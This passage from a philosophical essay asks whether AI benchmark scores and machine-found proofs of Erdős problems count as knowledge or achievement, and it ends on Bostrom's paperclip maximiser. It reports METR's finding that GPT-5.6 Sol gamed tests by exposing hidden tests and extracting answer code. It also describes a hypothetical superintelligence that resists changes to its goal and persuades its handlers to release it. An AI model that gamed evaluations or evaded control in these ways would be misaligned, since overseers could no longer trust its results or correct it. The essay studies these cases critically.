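The mathematics in FrontierMath Tier 4 is more obviously the kind of thing perfectionists admire. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes the original set as 50 research-level problems, written by professional mathematicians, that can take experts weeks. The model works with a programming tool and then submits a final answer of a specified type, which can be marked because the people who set the problems already know the answers.

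OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling with 98%, and the Chinese outlet QbitAI gave the score more exactly as 97.6%. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, the set had 43 problems by then, two of them public, and the main score covers only the 41 private ones. A score of 97.6% fits 40 right answers out of 41.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 the institute corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7, so 19 had been flawed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* mentions an earlier mistake in the grading program, which meant Epoch had to re-mark old answers. In cases like that, the score changed months after the work was done, even though the work was no better or worse than before.

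OpenAI's involvement with the benchmark is another reason for caution. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and held the solutions to 28 of the 48 problems that were private at the time. That could have inflated its models' scores, but the model Epoch was testing showed no sign of this. It solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI held and 55% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Epoch published this before Astra came out, so it includes no such breakdown for Astra.

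If the answers are right and Astra found them honestly, it did a good deal of difficult mathematical reasoning well. The score depends only on the final answer, so elegant and ugly arguments for the same answer earn the same mark, and so would a mistaken argument that happened to come out right. With problems this hard, right answers are good evidence of good reasoning, but they don't show which of the forty solutions a mathematician would admire.

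Known answers also limit the record's value. A student who works out a hard theorem for herself has achieved something even if her professor already knew it, and a machine's solution could be an achievement in the same sense. But to add to what other people know, the machine would have to solve problems that nobody has solved. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra scored 3%, or two problems, on a set of 68 such problems. Many mathematicians would rather have solved those two than the other forty, so the lower score may well represent the greater achievement.

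### A time horizon with three values

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability in hours. It gives a model more than 100 software tasks and times how long each one takes people, from a few minutes to about a day. It then fits a curve to the results to find the length of task that the model would complete half the time, called the 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a horizon of 11 hours refers to the time a person would need, not the time the model worked.

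A horizon is therefore an estimate taken from a curve, so the model may not have attempted any task of exactly that length.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. By cheating METR meant exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task ruled out. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests it would later have to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR worked out the horizon in three ways:

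| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | outside the range METR trusts |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work, though the longest tasks in the test take about a day. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other evidence that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review what METR published, but METR says the review did not change any of its conclusions.

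A teacher who catches a pupil copying can likewise give the paper no marks, let the marks stand or throw the paper out. Giving no marks is a fair judgement of what the pupil did but a poor guide to what he could have done, because he may have been able to answer honestly. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, an attempt in which the model was not trying to solve the task as set gives very little evidence of whether it could. That favours discarding such attempts, but doing so left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

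Some of the attempts, such as exposing a hidden test, took real skill with software. But Sol used that skill to avoid the task, so anyone who reads 270 hours as a measure of excellent engineering credits Sol with work it did not do.

Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the 50% standard does not measure reliable performance, and points out that the graph covers only software. Reliability is part of what Harding and Sharadin mean by a capability, so on their account a model does not strictly have the capability to do tasks at its 50% horizon. METR also publishes horizons at 80% success, which are much shorter. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that records of actual work inside AI companies give even shorter horizons, though such records belong with the evidence about deployment.

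The more basic limit is the choice of tasks. Lee (2026) says in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's tasks, like those of most benchmarks, are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, whereas people at work often have to decide what needs doing and may disagree about whether they did it well. Witkin is a much harsher critic. In *Against the METR graph*, he thinks the benchmark reveals almost nothing about what AI will do to work, and he quotes METR's own admission that automatic marking reduces the need for "sensible value judgments". Witkin seems too dismissive, since a model that can finish a day's programming unaided has an ability that earlier models lacked. But he is right that some abilities never appear on the graph.

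METR has repeatedly acknowledged limits in what benchmarks measure. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it noted that the change had slightly altered the quantity it was estimating. In November it reported on Anthropic, whose models were improving at nearly twice their earlier pace according to the company's own index of benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real gain. METR added that the index could understate future progress if AI takes over more of the research.

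Easily verified tasks are a reasonable starting point for tracking programming ability. But nobody has a way to automatically score friendship, moral virtue or the appreciation of beauty, so benchmarks leave out some of what perfectionists think matters most to a good life.

### Vallor's objection to the word "superhuman"

The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks that people who call AI superhuman because of such results have forgotten what a human being is. At a conference in September 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Vallor 2024), she distinguishes superhuman speed or accuracy from *being* superhuman, which would mean being more than human. She worries that the word "superhuman" devalues human agency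 by suggesting that our worth was always a matter of efficient output.

The example of pocket calculators supports Vallor, since they have beaten everyone at arithmetic for decades and nobody calls them superhuman beings. Legg and Hutter mention that memory and mental arithmetic once seemed defining marks of intelligence, and that we dropped them when they proved trivial for machines. A sceptic might suspect that people will do the same with whatever AI masters next, but Vallor's list doesn't look improvised in response to machines' successes, because empathy and moral intelligence mattered to people long before there were computers.

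The best reply to Vallor is that performance is the only evidence anyone has. We can't look inside other people to check for empathy or understanding, so we infer them from what people do, as Um observed about virtue. She writes that an AI tool is "dark inside", and a defender of testing can ask how she knows. If she relies on how the machines perform, then improvement must count in their favour, and they have improved a great deal since 2024. If she relies on how they are made, she needs a theory of which kinds of construction can support a mind, and philosophers don't agree on one.

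The reply makes it hard to be as certain as Vallor is. But it doesn't justify the word "superhuman", because performance includes much more than test results. How a woman treats a difficult brother over twenty years is also performance, and better evidence of her character than any questionnaire. Someone who accepts the reply should want to see many kinds of conduct before ranking an AI above us, including kinds that nobody can score automatically.

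Even when we have only one kind of evidence for something, that evidence may not be what we care about. Tears may be our only sign that a stranger is grieving, but we are sorry about the grief. Similarly, a successionist who says an AI's life would be worth more than ours should hope that high scores are signs of something good in that life, such as understanding. Whether they are depends on what knowing and achieving require, and no benchmark tests for that directly.

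### Exam marks and what follows them

A test run is a use of ability, so it is worth more than a stored file. If a machine can know and achieve things, Astra did some of both while working on the forty problems, just as a student may understand something for the first time during an exam. The artificial setting gives a perfectionist no reason to dismiss this.

However, it is hard to see how the amount of excellence could be proportional to the score. If a laboratory ran the same forty problems through the same model a thousand times, the estimate would become more precise and the score would hardly change, but few people would think the model had achieved a thousand times as much. And if the laboratory tested two identical copies of a model, then deleted one that evening and set the other to work on useful mathematics for ten years, their scores would be the same.

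The same is true of people. Anna, who went on to prove theorems, and Clara, who gave up mathematics, may well have received the same mark in their last examination. The mark would have been a fair record of each one's work that day and a fair estimate of what each could do. An admissions tutor who saw only their marks would have expected as much from Clara as from Anna.

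## A machine proves a theorem: what knowing and achieving would require

Anna proved theorems after her last examination, and in 2026 AI systems began to settle well-known open conjectures too. Their mathematics is the best candidate so far for an excellence that a machine has exercised, because nobody knew the answers in advance. But a proof can be useful without being anyone's excellence, just as a good harvest is not an achievement of the field. A perfectionist who wants to credit the machine has to ask whether it knew or understood what it proved, and whether proving it was an achievement.

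### Sixty-eight open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems. Some became central to whole subfields, and others attracted almost no attention. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues them on a website. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that Bloom picked 68 of the 652 still unsolved in August 2026, aiming for the most interesting and difficult. He included a problem only if a human solution would have merited a paper in a high-level journal.

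Epoch gave five models one attempt at each problem, with no human help and a limit of $300 in computing costs and 72 hours of working time. A model had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A then-unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in about 15 hours each. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom also describe less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, which raised its total to five problems.

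| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together, including 172 failures on 56 of the other problems, cost more than $220,000. The official run cost about $20,000.

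Problem 1 was probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems. In 1931, when he was 18, he became interested in sets of whole numbers in which no two selections add up to the same total. The sets 1, 2, 4, 8 and 3, 5, 6, 7 both have this property, but the largest number in the second is smaller. He conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. If the numbers are powers of 2, starting from 1, the largest is half of 2ⁿ, and the best earlier construction reduced the fraction to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be made as small as one likes.

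OpenAI has since gone further with a stronger, unreleased model. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, with a Lean version, that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. In October the company published 722 manuscripts from the same model, many with Lean proofs. It warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors, according to TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). By 29 October Adamczewski and Bloom listed 17 of their 68 problems as solved, many of them by that release. Their list covers only those 68 problems, so it can't confirm the rest of the manuscripts, and somebody still has to read the arguments that have no Lean proof.

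Lean checks very reliably whether a proof establishes a formal statement. Epoch accepts a submission only if a separate program, which the model cannot tamper with, confirms that it proves exactly the stated conjecture from permitted axioms. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches Erdős's question, and Bloom did this for the statements that Epoch had used AI to write. Mathematicians also have to judge whether a result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about ten results that OpenAI announced in August, none of which had yet been peer reviewed.

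Leaving aside whether the machine is conscious and whether the theorem was worth proving, a perfectionist could require any of the following before calling such a proof the machine's own excellence.

- The machine knows the theorem, which means at least that it believes it and that its belief is true because of its own competence. Some philosophers also require that it was trying to reach the truth.
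- The machine understands the theorem, in the sense that it grasps why the result holds.
- The machine has achieved something, because it produced the proof competently and through a process that was difficult.

Many would add that the achiever must have its own goal and must be a single subject that lasts from the start of the work to the end. It is hard to say this of the roughly 10,000 agents that, according to TechSpot, worked on the fluid equations for 88 hours.

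### Does a language agent believe anything?

Knowing a theorem requires believing it. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some AI systems have beliefs. They discuss "language agents", in which software around a language model stores observations, goals and plans as sentences and feeds them back to the model to choose the agent's next action. In one experiment, such agents lived in a simulated village. One agent, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the residents and asked what they would like to do there.

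On one popular theory, believing something means being disposed to act as if it were true, given what you want. On another, it means having an inner representation that carries the right meaning and has the right effects on behaviour. The sentences in the agent's memory seem to meet both conditions, since they have meanings and steer what the agent does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find that almost all the theories they consider allow such agents to have beliefs and desires. The exceptions are theories that tie belief to conscious experience or to the particular workings of the human mind.

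The paper also discusses when apparent beliefs are not real. A marionette can move as if it wanted something, but the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain what it does. Astra differs from a marionette because, although Epoch chose the problem and supplied the tools, nobody at Epoch had a proof in mind. Epoch's software also gave Astra a persistent memory, a to-do list and helpers to delegate work to, so Astra was a language agent of roughly the kind the paper describes.

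Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini see little to stop a system from having knowledge if it has beliefs, because it can form those beliefs by methods as reliable as anyone could ask for. This is a strong argument against the view that machines obviously know nothing. It is less conclusive about whether a system knows a particular theorem, since the system can write out a proof without relying on the result for anything else. One could test whether Astra believes the theorem it proved by checking whether it uses the theorem in later work, gives it up when someone finds a real gap in the proof, and defends it against a bad objection, which a model that agrees with whoever spoke last would not do.

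### Success through competence

A true belief isn't always knowledge, because people sometimes guess right. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), the philosopher Ernest Sosa explains the difference by comparing a belief to an archer's shot. The shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if the archer shoots skilfully, and apt if it hits the target *because* of her skill. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back on target, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Sosa holds that knowledge is apt belief, meaning belief that is true because of the believer's competence.

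Lean can check that a proof is correct, but not whether it was found through skill, because it would also accept a proof that someone found by luck. Given enough time, a program that submitted random text to Lean would produce a proof without being any good at mathematics.

Repeated attempts are the best evidence that Astra was not merely lucky. It disproved problem 74 every time it tried, and Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that the six disproofs contain three different arguments. It also proved problem 126 every time, again apparently with three different arguments. Luck is an unlikely explanation for succeeding every time in several different ways. Problems 548 and 571 are weaker evidence, since Astra solved each in only one of three attempts. But ability doesn't always require a high success rate. A baseball player who gets a hit one time in three, for example, is a very good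 batter.

It is harder to say how much of the competence was Astra's. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but it had found solutions that people had already published. Finding published solutions is a useful skill, but it is different from solving the problems. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results OpenAI announced in August used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the fluid-equations proof has also raised questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research.

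A model cannot copy a complete solution to a problem that nobody has solved. But Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change in known methods, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. Human mathematicians build on other people's methods too, and someone who adds only a small last step to a proof has still proved the theorem. How much credit Astra deserves depends on how much of its proof earlier work had supplied. Mathematicians could find out by comparing its working, step by step, with the literature. A stricter test would be to train a model only on papers published before a certain date, and see whether it could prove what people later proved with new ideas.

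Sosa calls apt belief "animal" knowledge. "Reflective" knowledge also requires a competent view of how reliable one's belief is. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) claim in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* that knowledge passed only among machines is at most animal knowledge. They are promoting a computer memory of their own design as part of the remedy. Sosa's distinction does not exclude machines by definition. One could ask Astra, before each submission, how likely Lean is to accept its proof, and compare its answers with the results. If Astra were usually right about which proofs Lean would accept, it would have at least the beginnings of reflective knowledge.

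### The motive to reach the truth

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski sets a stricter requirement for knowledge. In *Virtues of the Mind* (1996) she argues that knowledge comes from acts of intellectual virtue, such as carefulness or open-mindedness, and that someone with these virtues is motivated to reach the truth. She thinks reliability cannot explain why knowledge is better than mere true belief. In a later paper she illustrates this by pointing out that a good cup of espresso tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine.

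It is hard to tell what motive Astra had, if any. It might have been trying to find out whether the conjecture was true, or only to produce something the checker would accept. In Epoch's run the two aims led to the same behaviour, because the designers had blocked every way of cheating they could think of. Elsewhere they can lead to different behaviour. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the test when it could have done the task instead.

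A researcher could plant a mistake to test whether a system wants the truth or only wants to pass. For example, they could translate a conjecture into Lean badly, so that a trick proves the formal statement without settling the conjecture. A mathematician who wanted the truth would point out the mistake, while a system that wanted only to pass would submit the trick. If the system also hid that it was a trick, it would be hard to say it cared about the truth at all.

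But Zagzebski's condition seems too strong as a general account of knowledge. A man woken by thunder knows there is a storm, whatever his motives. A mathematician who proves a theorem purely to humiliate a rival still knows the theorem. Her motive seems to matter more to how much we admire her than to whether she knows it. Since perfectionists value knowledge as an excellence, they might accept that Astra knew the theorem but give its knowledge less weight if Astra had no interest in the truth.

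### Seeing why the result holds

A person can know *that* a theorem is true without understanding *why*. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. He said he had found it using Claude Fable 5. Anyone can verify it with a brief calculation. According to Chuma and colleagues, the mathematician Terence Tao remarked that, presented in this way, the construction looks like a "massive miracle". Tao already knew that the counterexample was correct when he went on to write a "digestion" of it, working out for himself how it came about.

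Bloom has been doing the same for the Erdős problems. Astra disproved the conjecture in problem 1 by constructing a sequence of matrices (square tables of numbers) and turning them into sets with the required property. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom recast it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points in space) and found this more natural. Adamczewski and Bloom write that they can be confident the proofs are correct, but that nobody has yet properly digested them.

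Formal proofs make this harder. An OpenAI model's disproof of another Erdős conjecture, about points a fixed distance apart, is 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose. Epoch AI reports that the Lean version has 1.2 million lines, mostly because it has to derive from first principles a deep result that the prose version cites. Nobody could come to understand the theorem by reading the Lean version through, although it gives a better guarantee that the theorem is true.

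Whether Astra itself understood is an open question. Mathematicians could investigate this as they would with a student, by asking which assumptions the argument needs and what goes wrong without them. The disproof of problem 74 would make a good test. Erdős and two colleagues had asked about networks that are almost two-colourable. After deleting only a few links from any finite part of such a network, one can colour its points with two colours so that joined points always differ. They suspected that the whole network might still need infinitely many colours, however few links one had to delete. Astra proved that three colours are always enough if the number of deletions grows slowly enough with the size of the part. Its formal theorem does not specify how slowly, but Bloom thinks the argument gives a definite rate. If Astra could find that rate in its own argument, or say which step would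 fail for faster growth, that would be good evidence that it understood.

If Astra did not understand its proof, the proof adds to the world's understanding only when people like Bloom work through it. Adamczewski and Bloom say that the impact of such results on mathematics will depend on human experts doing this. This matters for successionism because if machines of that kind replaced us, the proofs would remain but nobody would understand why the theorems were true. Chuma and colleagues call such results "rootless". They report Tao's worry that AI solutions often lead to less follow-up work than human ones, because the people who prompted them cannot answer questions or give talks about them. But Quanta Magazine reports that one earlier AI solution was influential, and that within days related techniques had solved other important problems.

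### The climber and the helicopter

*Not Always Worth the Effort* (Hirji 2018) sets out and then criticises Gwen Bradford's account of achievement. On this account, an achievement is a difficult process, such as writing a novel, that leads to a product, and the achiever must cause the product competently. A woman who stumbles on a cure for cancer by accident has therefore not achieved it, however many lives it saves.

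Bradford argues that an achievement's value does not simply come from the value of its product. If being at the top of Mount Everest were what mattered, climbing it would just be a slower way to get there than taking a helicopter. She also imagines two novelists, Smith and Jones, who write equally good books. Smith has the usual frustrations, while Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog and finds the writing agonising. Bradford thinks Jones has achieved more because he had to make more effort. For her, making an effort is exercising the will.

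Lean can confirm only that a machine's proof is correct. The process and the product are easy to identify because Epoch keeps a full record of each attempt. Competent causing is close to Sosa's aptness, so the same evidence bears on it, and that evidence favors Astra on problems 74 and 126. The remaining condition is difficulty, which for Bradford always means difficulty for the one who does it. Tying shoelaces is no achievement for most adults, but it may be one for somebody with advanced Parkinson's disease.

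### Does ease make the achievement smaller?

If difficulty is effort, a more able being achieves less by doing a given task, because the task takes it less effort. Bradford accepts this for people. She concludes that when a virtuoso effortlessly plays one of Paganini's violin caprices, the performance is no achievement for him. Hirji observes that a third grader's solution to a simple equation might then be as great an achievement as a brilliant mathematician's new proof, if the two work equally hard. On this view, a superintelligence that settled problem 1 in a second, without effort, would have achieved nothing by it, while Astra might have achieved something in 27 hours.

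It also doesn't help if the more able being does more. Suppose a problem takes an amount of work *d*, and a being of ability *a* solves it with effort *d/a*. If the being works at full effort for a time *T*, it solves *aT/d* problems. Its total effort is *d/a* × *aT/d* = *T*, whatever its ability.

$$\frac{d}{a} \times \frac{aT}{d} = T$$

Ability cancels out of the total. A machine ten times as able as Anna would prove ten theorems for each of hers, with a tenth of the effort on each, so its total would equal hers. Choosing problems ten times as hard would restore the effort per theorem, but then it would prove only as many as she does. This calculation is crude, because Bradford is concerned with how intense an effort is, and she also values the exercise of reason in an achievement and the way the parts of the process form a unity. Even so, a successionist should be wary of her theory, because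 the total rises with *T*, the time spent working hard, and not with ability. A machine could have an advantage there, since it doesn't sleep and its owner can run many copies, but that advantage would come from working more.

The argument from ability fits better with a proposal by von Kriegstein that Hirji discusses. He thinks that a gifted athlete who runs a record-breaking race achieves more than a recreational runner who tries equally hard and barely finishes. He therefore adds another kind of difficulty, on which a task is difficult if an adult of average abilities would probably fail at it. All 68 Erdős problems are difficult by that standard, so a machine that solved them with ease would still have achieved something. The standard is awkward for machines, though, because a pocket calculator does sums that the average adult would get wrong. If a calculator achieves nothing, it must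 be because it does not do the sums competently in the relevant sense, or because the average human is the wrong comparison for it. Even if we accept the standard, it gives credit only for races run and theorems proved.

### Counting compute as effort

A successionist who likes Bradford's theory might say that machines do make an effort, measured by the compute they use. In the Erdős attempts, Astra disproved problem 1 twice, with what Adamczewski and Bloom believe is essentially the same argument, but one disproof cost $405 and the other $1,384. If compute were effort, the second would be more than three times the achievement. Bradford need not find that absurd, as she might say that Astra, like Jones, had a harder time on the more expensive attempt.

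Money is clearly the wrong measure of effort, however, because the price of the same work can change. When Epoch ran the benchmark, OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so Epoch used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra's cheaper disproof of problem 1 came in the official run and was within the $300 limit at Sol's prices. At Astra's own prices it had cost $405, so Epoch removed it from the score.

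The number of operations is a better measure, since it doesn't depend on prices. But a language model uses roughly as many operations to write a word of a birthday message as to write a word of the crucial step in a proof. So the count measures how long the model worked, but is little help in judging how hard it was trying. Similarly, people's brains use nearly as much energy when they daydream as when they do algebra.

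For Bradford, the effort that matters is an exercise of the will, which von Kriegstein describes as the capacity to carry out a choice through perseverance. There are hints of something like a will in AI systems. Some models give up early, and Epoch's software showed Astra how much of its budget was left so that it could pace itself. But pacing oneself isn't the same as resisting the wish to stop, and most of Astra's unsuccessful attempts ended because the money ran out. An experimenter could let a model stop at any time, offer it an easier problem halfway through, and see whether it kept working on the hard one when success looked unlikely. If some models persevered in this way and others did not, and the difference held across many kinds of task, it would be more natural to speak of a machine's will. Without such results, the amount of compute a model uses is evidence of what an attempt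 cost, but not of an exercise of the will.

### Working at the limit

Hirji thinks Bradford was wrong to explain every achievement by a single capacity. In one of her examples, taken from Virginia Woolf, William and Judith are equally gifted poets in Elizabethan England. William goes to school and then to the London theatres, and writes classics. Judith has chores and is forced into an early marriage, and manages only a few middling sonnets. Judith may well have exercised her will more than William, which on Bradford's theory would make her achievement greater. Hirji objects that this misses the tragedy, which is that Judith never realised her gift for poetry. She thinks William's work is the greater creative achievement, though Judith's may be the greater achievement of will.

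Hirji also thinks the virtuoso would rightly be proud of playing a very hard piece with ease, because the ease expresses how far he has developed his skill. If he injured his wrist after months of practice and never performed, she thinks he would have achieved less, although his skill would have been the same. Most people judge Clara's unused gift the same way.

Hirji requires an achievement to test the limit of one of the agent's capacities, rather than to be difficult. The capacities she suggests are theoretical and practical reason, creativity, physical ability, and probably the will. A professional athlete uses her physical ability when she walks across a room, but tests its limit only when she does something like run a record marathon.

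On this account, it no longer matters whether Astra strained, and the table of attempts becomes much more informative. Astra solved problem 571 once in three attempts, which suggests that the problem was close to its limit. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts, once for only $47, so that problem was probably well within its abilities. On Hirji's theory, the proof of problem 571 was therefore probably the greater achievement of theoretical reason. For a later model that could solve all 68 problems in an afternoon, either proof would be no more of an achievement than the athlete's walk across the room.

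Her theory also separates two kinds of difficulty that Bradford's treats as one. Much of the difficulty Judith faced was external to writing poetry. Similarly, a model that has found a good argument may have to spend most of its budget rebuilding standard results that are missing from Lean's library. That work might count as perseverance, if a machine can persevere, but it adds nothing to the discovery. Four of Astra's successes cost more than the $300 limit, so the limit may have kept it from showing what it could do, as lack of time did with Judith.

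Creativity in mathematics includes finding problems as well as solving them. Erdős was famous as much for the questions he asked as for the theorems he proved, and Bloom chose which of those questions to give the machines. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. A machine might show a smaller kind of creativity by finding its own lemmas on the way to a proof. To show the larger kind, it would have to pose questions that mathematicians found worth their time.

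Hirji's account suits the affirmative case better than Bradford's does. To show that an AI could have achievements, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the example of Voyager, an agent that plays the game Minecraft. Voyager plans how to craft an item and, when it succeeds, stores the instructions in a library of skills, which it uses to craft more complicated items. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that, if perfectionism is right, such a system could in time have a significant amount of well-being. They do not say that Voyager tries hard, but since it keeps moving on to items it could not make before, it plausibly works near its limit. A sceptic may still doubt whether adding instructions to a library perfects anyone's capacities. But Voyager uses its skills and keeps adding to them, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are not attributing value to unused ability.

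But limits are relative to the agent, so Hirji's theory doesn't favour abler beings. She considers two songwriters, Taylor and Katy, who work equally hard and both write the best songs they can. Taylor's songs are beautiful and Katy's are mediocre, but each has fully expressed her creative ability, and Hirji, much like Bradford, judges their achievements equally valuable. To match Anna, a successor ten times as able would have to work as close to its own limit as she did to hers. It could surpass her by doing so more often, or by having kinds of capacity she lacks, but not simply by being abler.

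## The paperclip maximiser: great ability fully used on a trivial end

On Hirji's account, a being achieves most when it works at the limit of its capacities. The paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, could do that constantly. It uses all its ability, so the doubts about sleeping experts and stored weights don't apply to it. If it still realises very little of value, perfectionists can't simply say that the good is the exercise of great capacities. They have to explain what else an activity needs to be valuable.

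### A superintelligence with one goal

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) argues that a superintelligence could have a single, "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it. He imagines a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing the machine's goal. The machine turns first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. It needn't hate anyone to do this, since people and their cities contain material it can use.

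A paperclip maximiser would have to be good at many things. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to develop space travel, molecular manufacturing and weapons that could disarm a nuclear power. He thinks that even one confined to a text interface might talk its handlers into releasing it. A paperclip maximiser would benefit from most of these skills and would use them very well.

Bostrom later named the underlying claim the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, a goal the agent has for its own sake. The argument is that if a system can predict the outcome of each possible plan, it can rank the plans by human happiness, knowledge gained or number of paperclips, and changing the criterion doesn't make its predictions worse. Definitions of superintelligence usually leave out goals too. *From AGI to ASI*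 (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a system more intelligent and cognitively capable than large organisations of humans, and a paperclip maximiser could meet that description.

Bostrom partly agrees with the common feeling that anything so clever would notice that paperclips are pointless. He thinks a superintelligence could do ethics better than we can, in so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning, but that its designers would still have to specify what motivates it. It could know what we would approve of and not be moved by it, much as an atheist can know what a religion forbids without feeling bound by it. If its top goal were making paperclips, it would also have no reason to change that goal, since it could see that doing so would lead to fewer paperclips.

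Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge something good without being at least slightly drawn to it. If they are right, the maximiser only predicts our moral judgements and makes none of its own, but it can still make paperclips. A better objection is that perhaps nobody will ever build a paperclip maximiser. Bostrom says that his argument about stable goals need not apply to people, who have competing drives and often no clear top goal, and an AI that learnt from human writing might be just as muddled. Even so, a perfectionist still has to say what the maximiser's activity would be worth.

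### What Hurka's measure would give it

In his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, Hurka gives the most exact account of what makes one achievement better than another. He prefers to rate achievements by formal properties, which concern how the goals are arranged and how far they reach, whatever the goals are. A classical philosopher might instead say that the best achievements are those with the best goals.

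In Hurka's model, each goal that someone achieves without luck has one unit of value, plus one unit for every other goal achieved as a means to it. If someone achieves a goal by means of two others, and each of those by means of two more, the four goals at the bottom have one unit each, the two in the middle have three each, and the one at the top has seven, for a total of 17. Seven unrelated achievements would have a total of only seven. Hurka introduces the same units for knowledge, where a general principle gains a unit for each fact it explains. He calls the model artificial but illustrative.

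The second feature is reach. In his second Uehiro lecture at Oxford, Hurka (2024) argued that a goal is more worth achieving the more times, places, objects and perhaps especially persons it covers. He suggests that pursuing such goals uses rational powers that other animals lack, and he cites Nietzsche's admiration for people who can set goals millennia ahead. Reach also explains why some knowledge is trivial. Knowing how many blades of grass a lawn has is worth almost nothing because the fact concerns one lawn at one time, whereas a law of motion holds for all objects everywhere.

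We call making paperclips a trivial goal because of what paperclips are. A formal measure of triviality leaves that out, so it does not count making paperclips across a galaxy for a million years as trivial.

To see how large the effect could be, compare the machine with Ruth, who founds a village school and keeps it open for forty years. If every goal rests on exactly two others, a hierarchy with *L* levels has a total value of

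$$(L-1)\times 2^{L}+1$$

units, which for three levels gives Hurka's 17. The numbers of levels for Ruth and the machine are invented.

| | Levels | Goals achieved | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurka's example | 3 | 7 | 17 |
| Ruth's school | 10 | 1,023 | 9,217 |
| Paperclip maximiser | 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 31 billion |

The machine's project is worth about 3.4 million schools like Ruth's. With eleven more levels, it would be worth more than eight billion such schools, one for every person alive. That would take about 2.2 trillion goals, or 22 for each of a hundred billion stars.

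Hurka has ways to reduce this lead. He says the value of extent must diminish and have an upper limit, since otherwise knowing a scientific law would be worth implausibly more than knowing a particular fact. He makes this point about knowledge, but it is natural to apply it to achievement too. Limiting how much a goal gains from its reach doesn't limit how many other goals it can organise, though. Hurka also suggests counting subordinate goals by type, and perhaps denying significant value to achievements whose steps are all of the same repetitive type. That would remove the lead the machine gets from its production line, but not the lead it gets from its physics, its starships or its campaign against people who object. If the machine's billion goals came in 10,000 types and Ruth's in 500, its final goal would score 10,001 to her 501.

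Giving extra weight to goals that involve persons helps Ruth, whose goals concern her pupils. But a formal measure can only count how many persons a goal involves, and a plan to remove everyone on Earth involves more persons than a plan to teach a village.

Hurka doesn't think rational activity is the whole of the good, so none of this refutes him. In *Value Theory*, he asks whether someone who carries out a complex plan to hurt many people isn't exercising rationality as much as if he were helping them. He takes the difficulty as a reason to think that the most plausible perfectionism contains several independent goods. The maximiser is a problem for a perfectionism that counts rational activity as the only good. A successionist would welcome that view, since it could be used to argue that a sufficiently able machine outranks us all, as long as it uses its ability.

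### Asking for a better end

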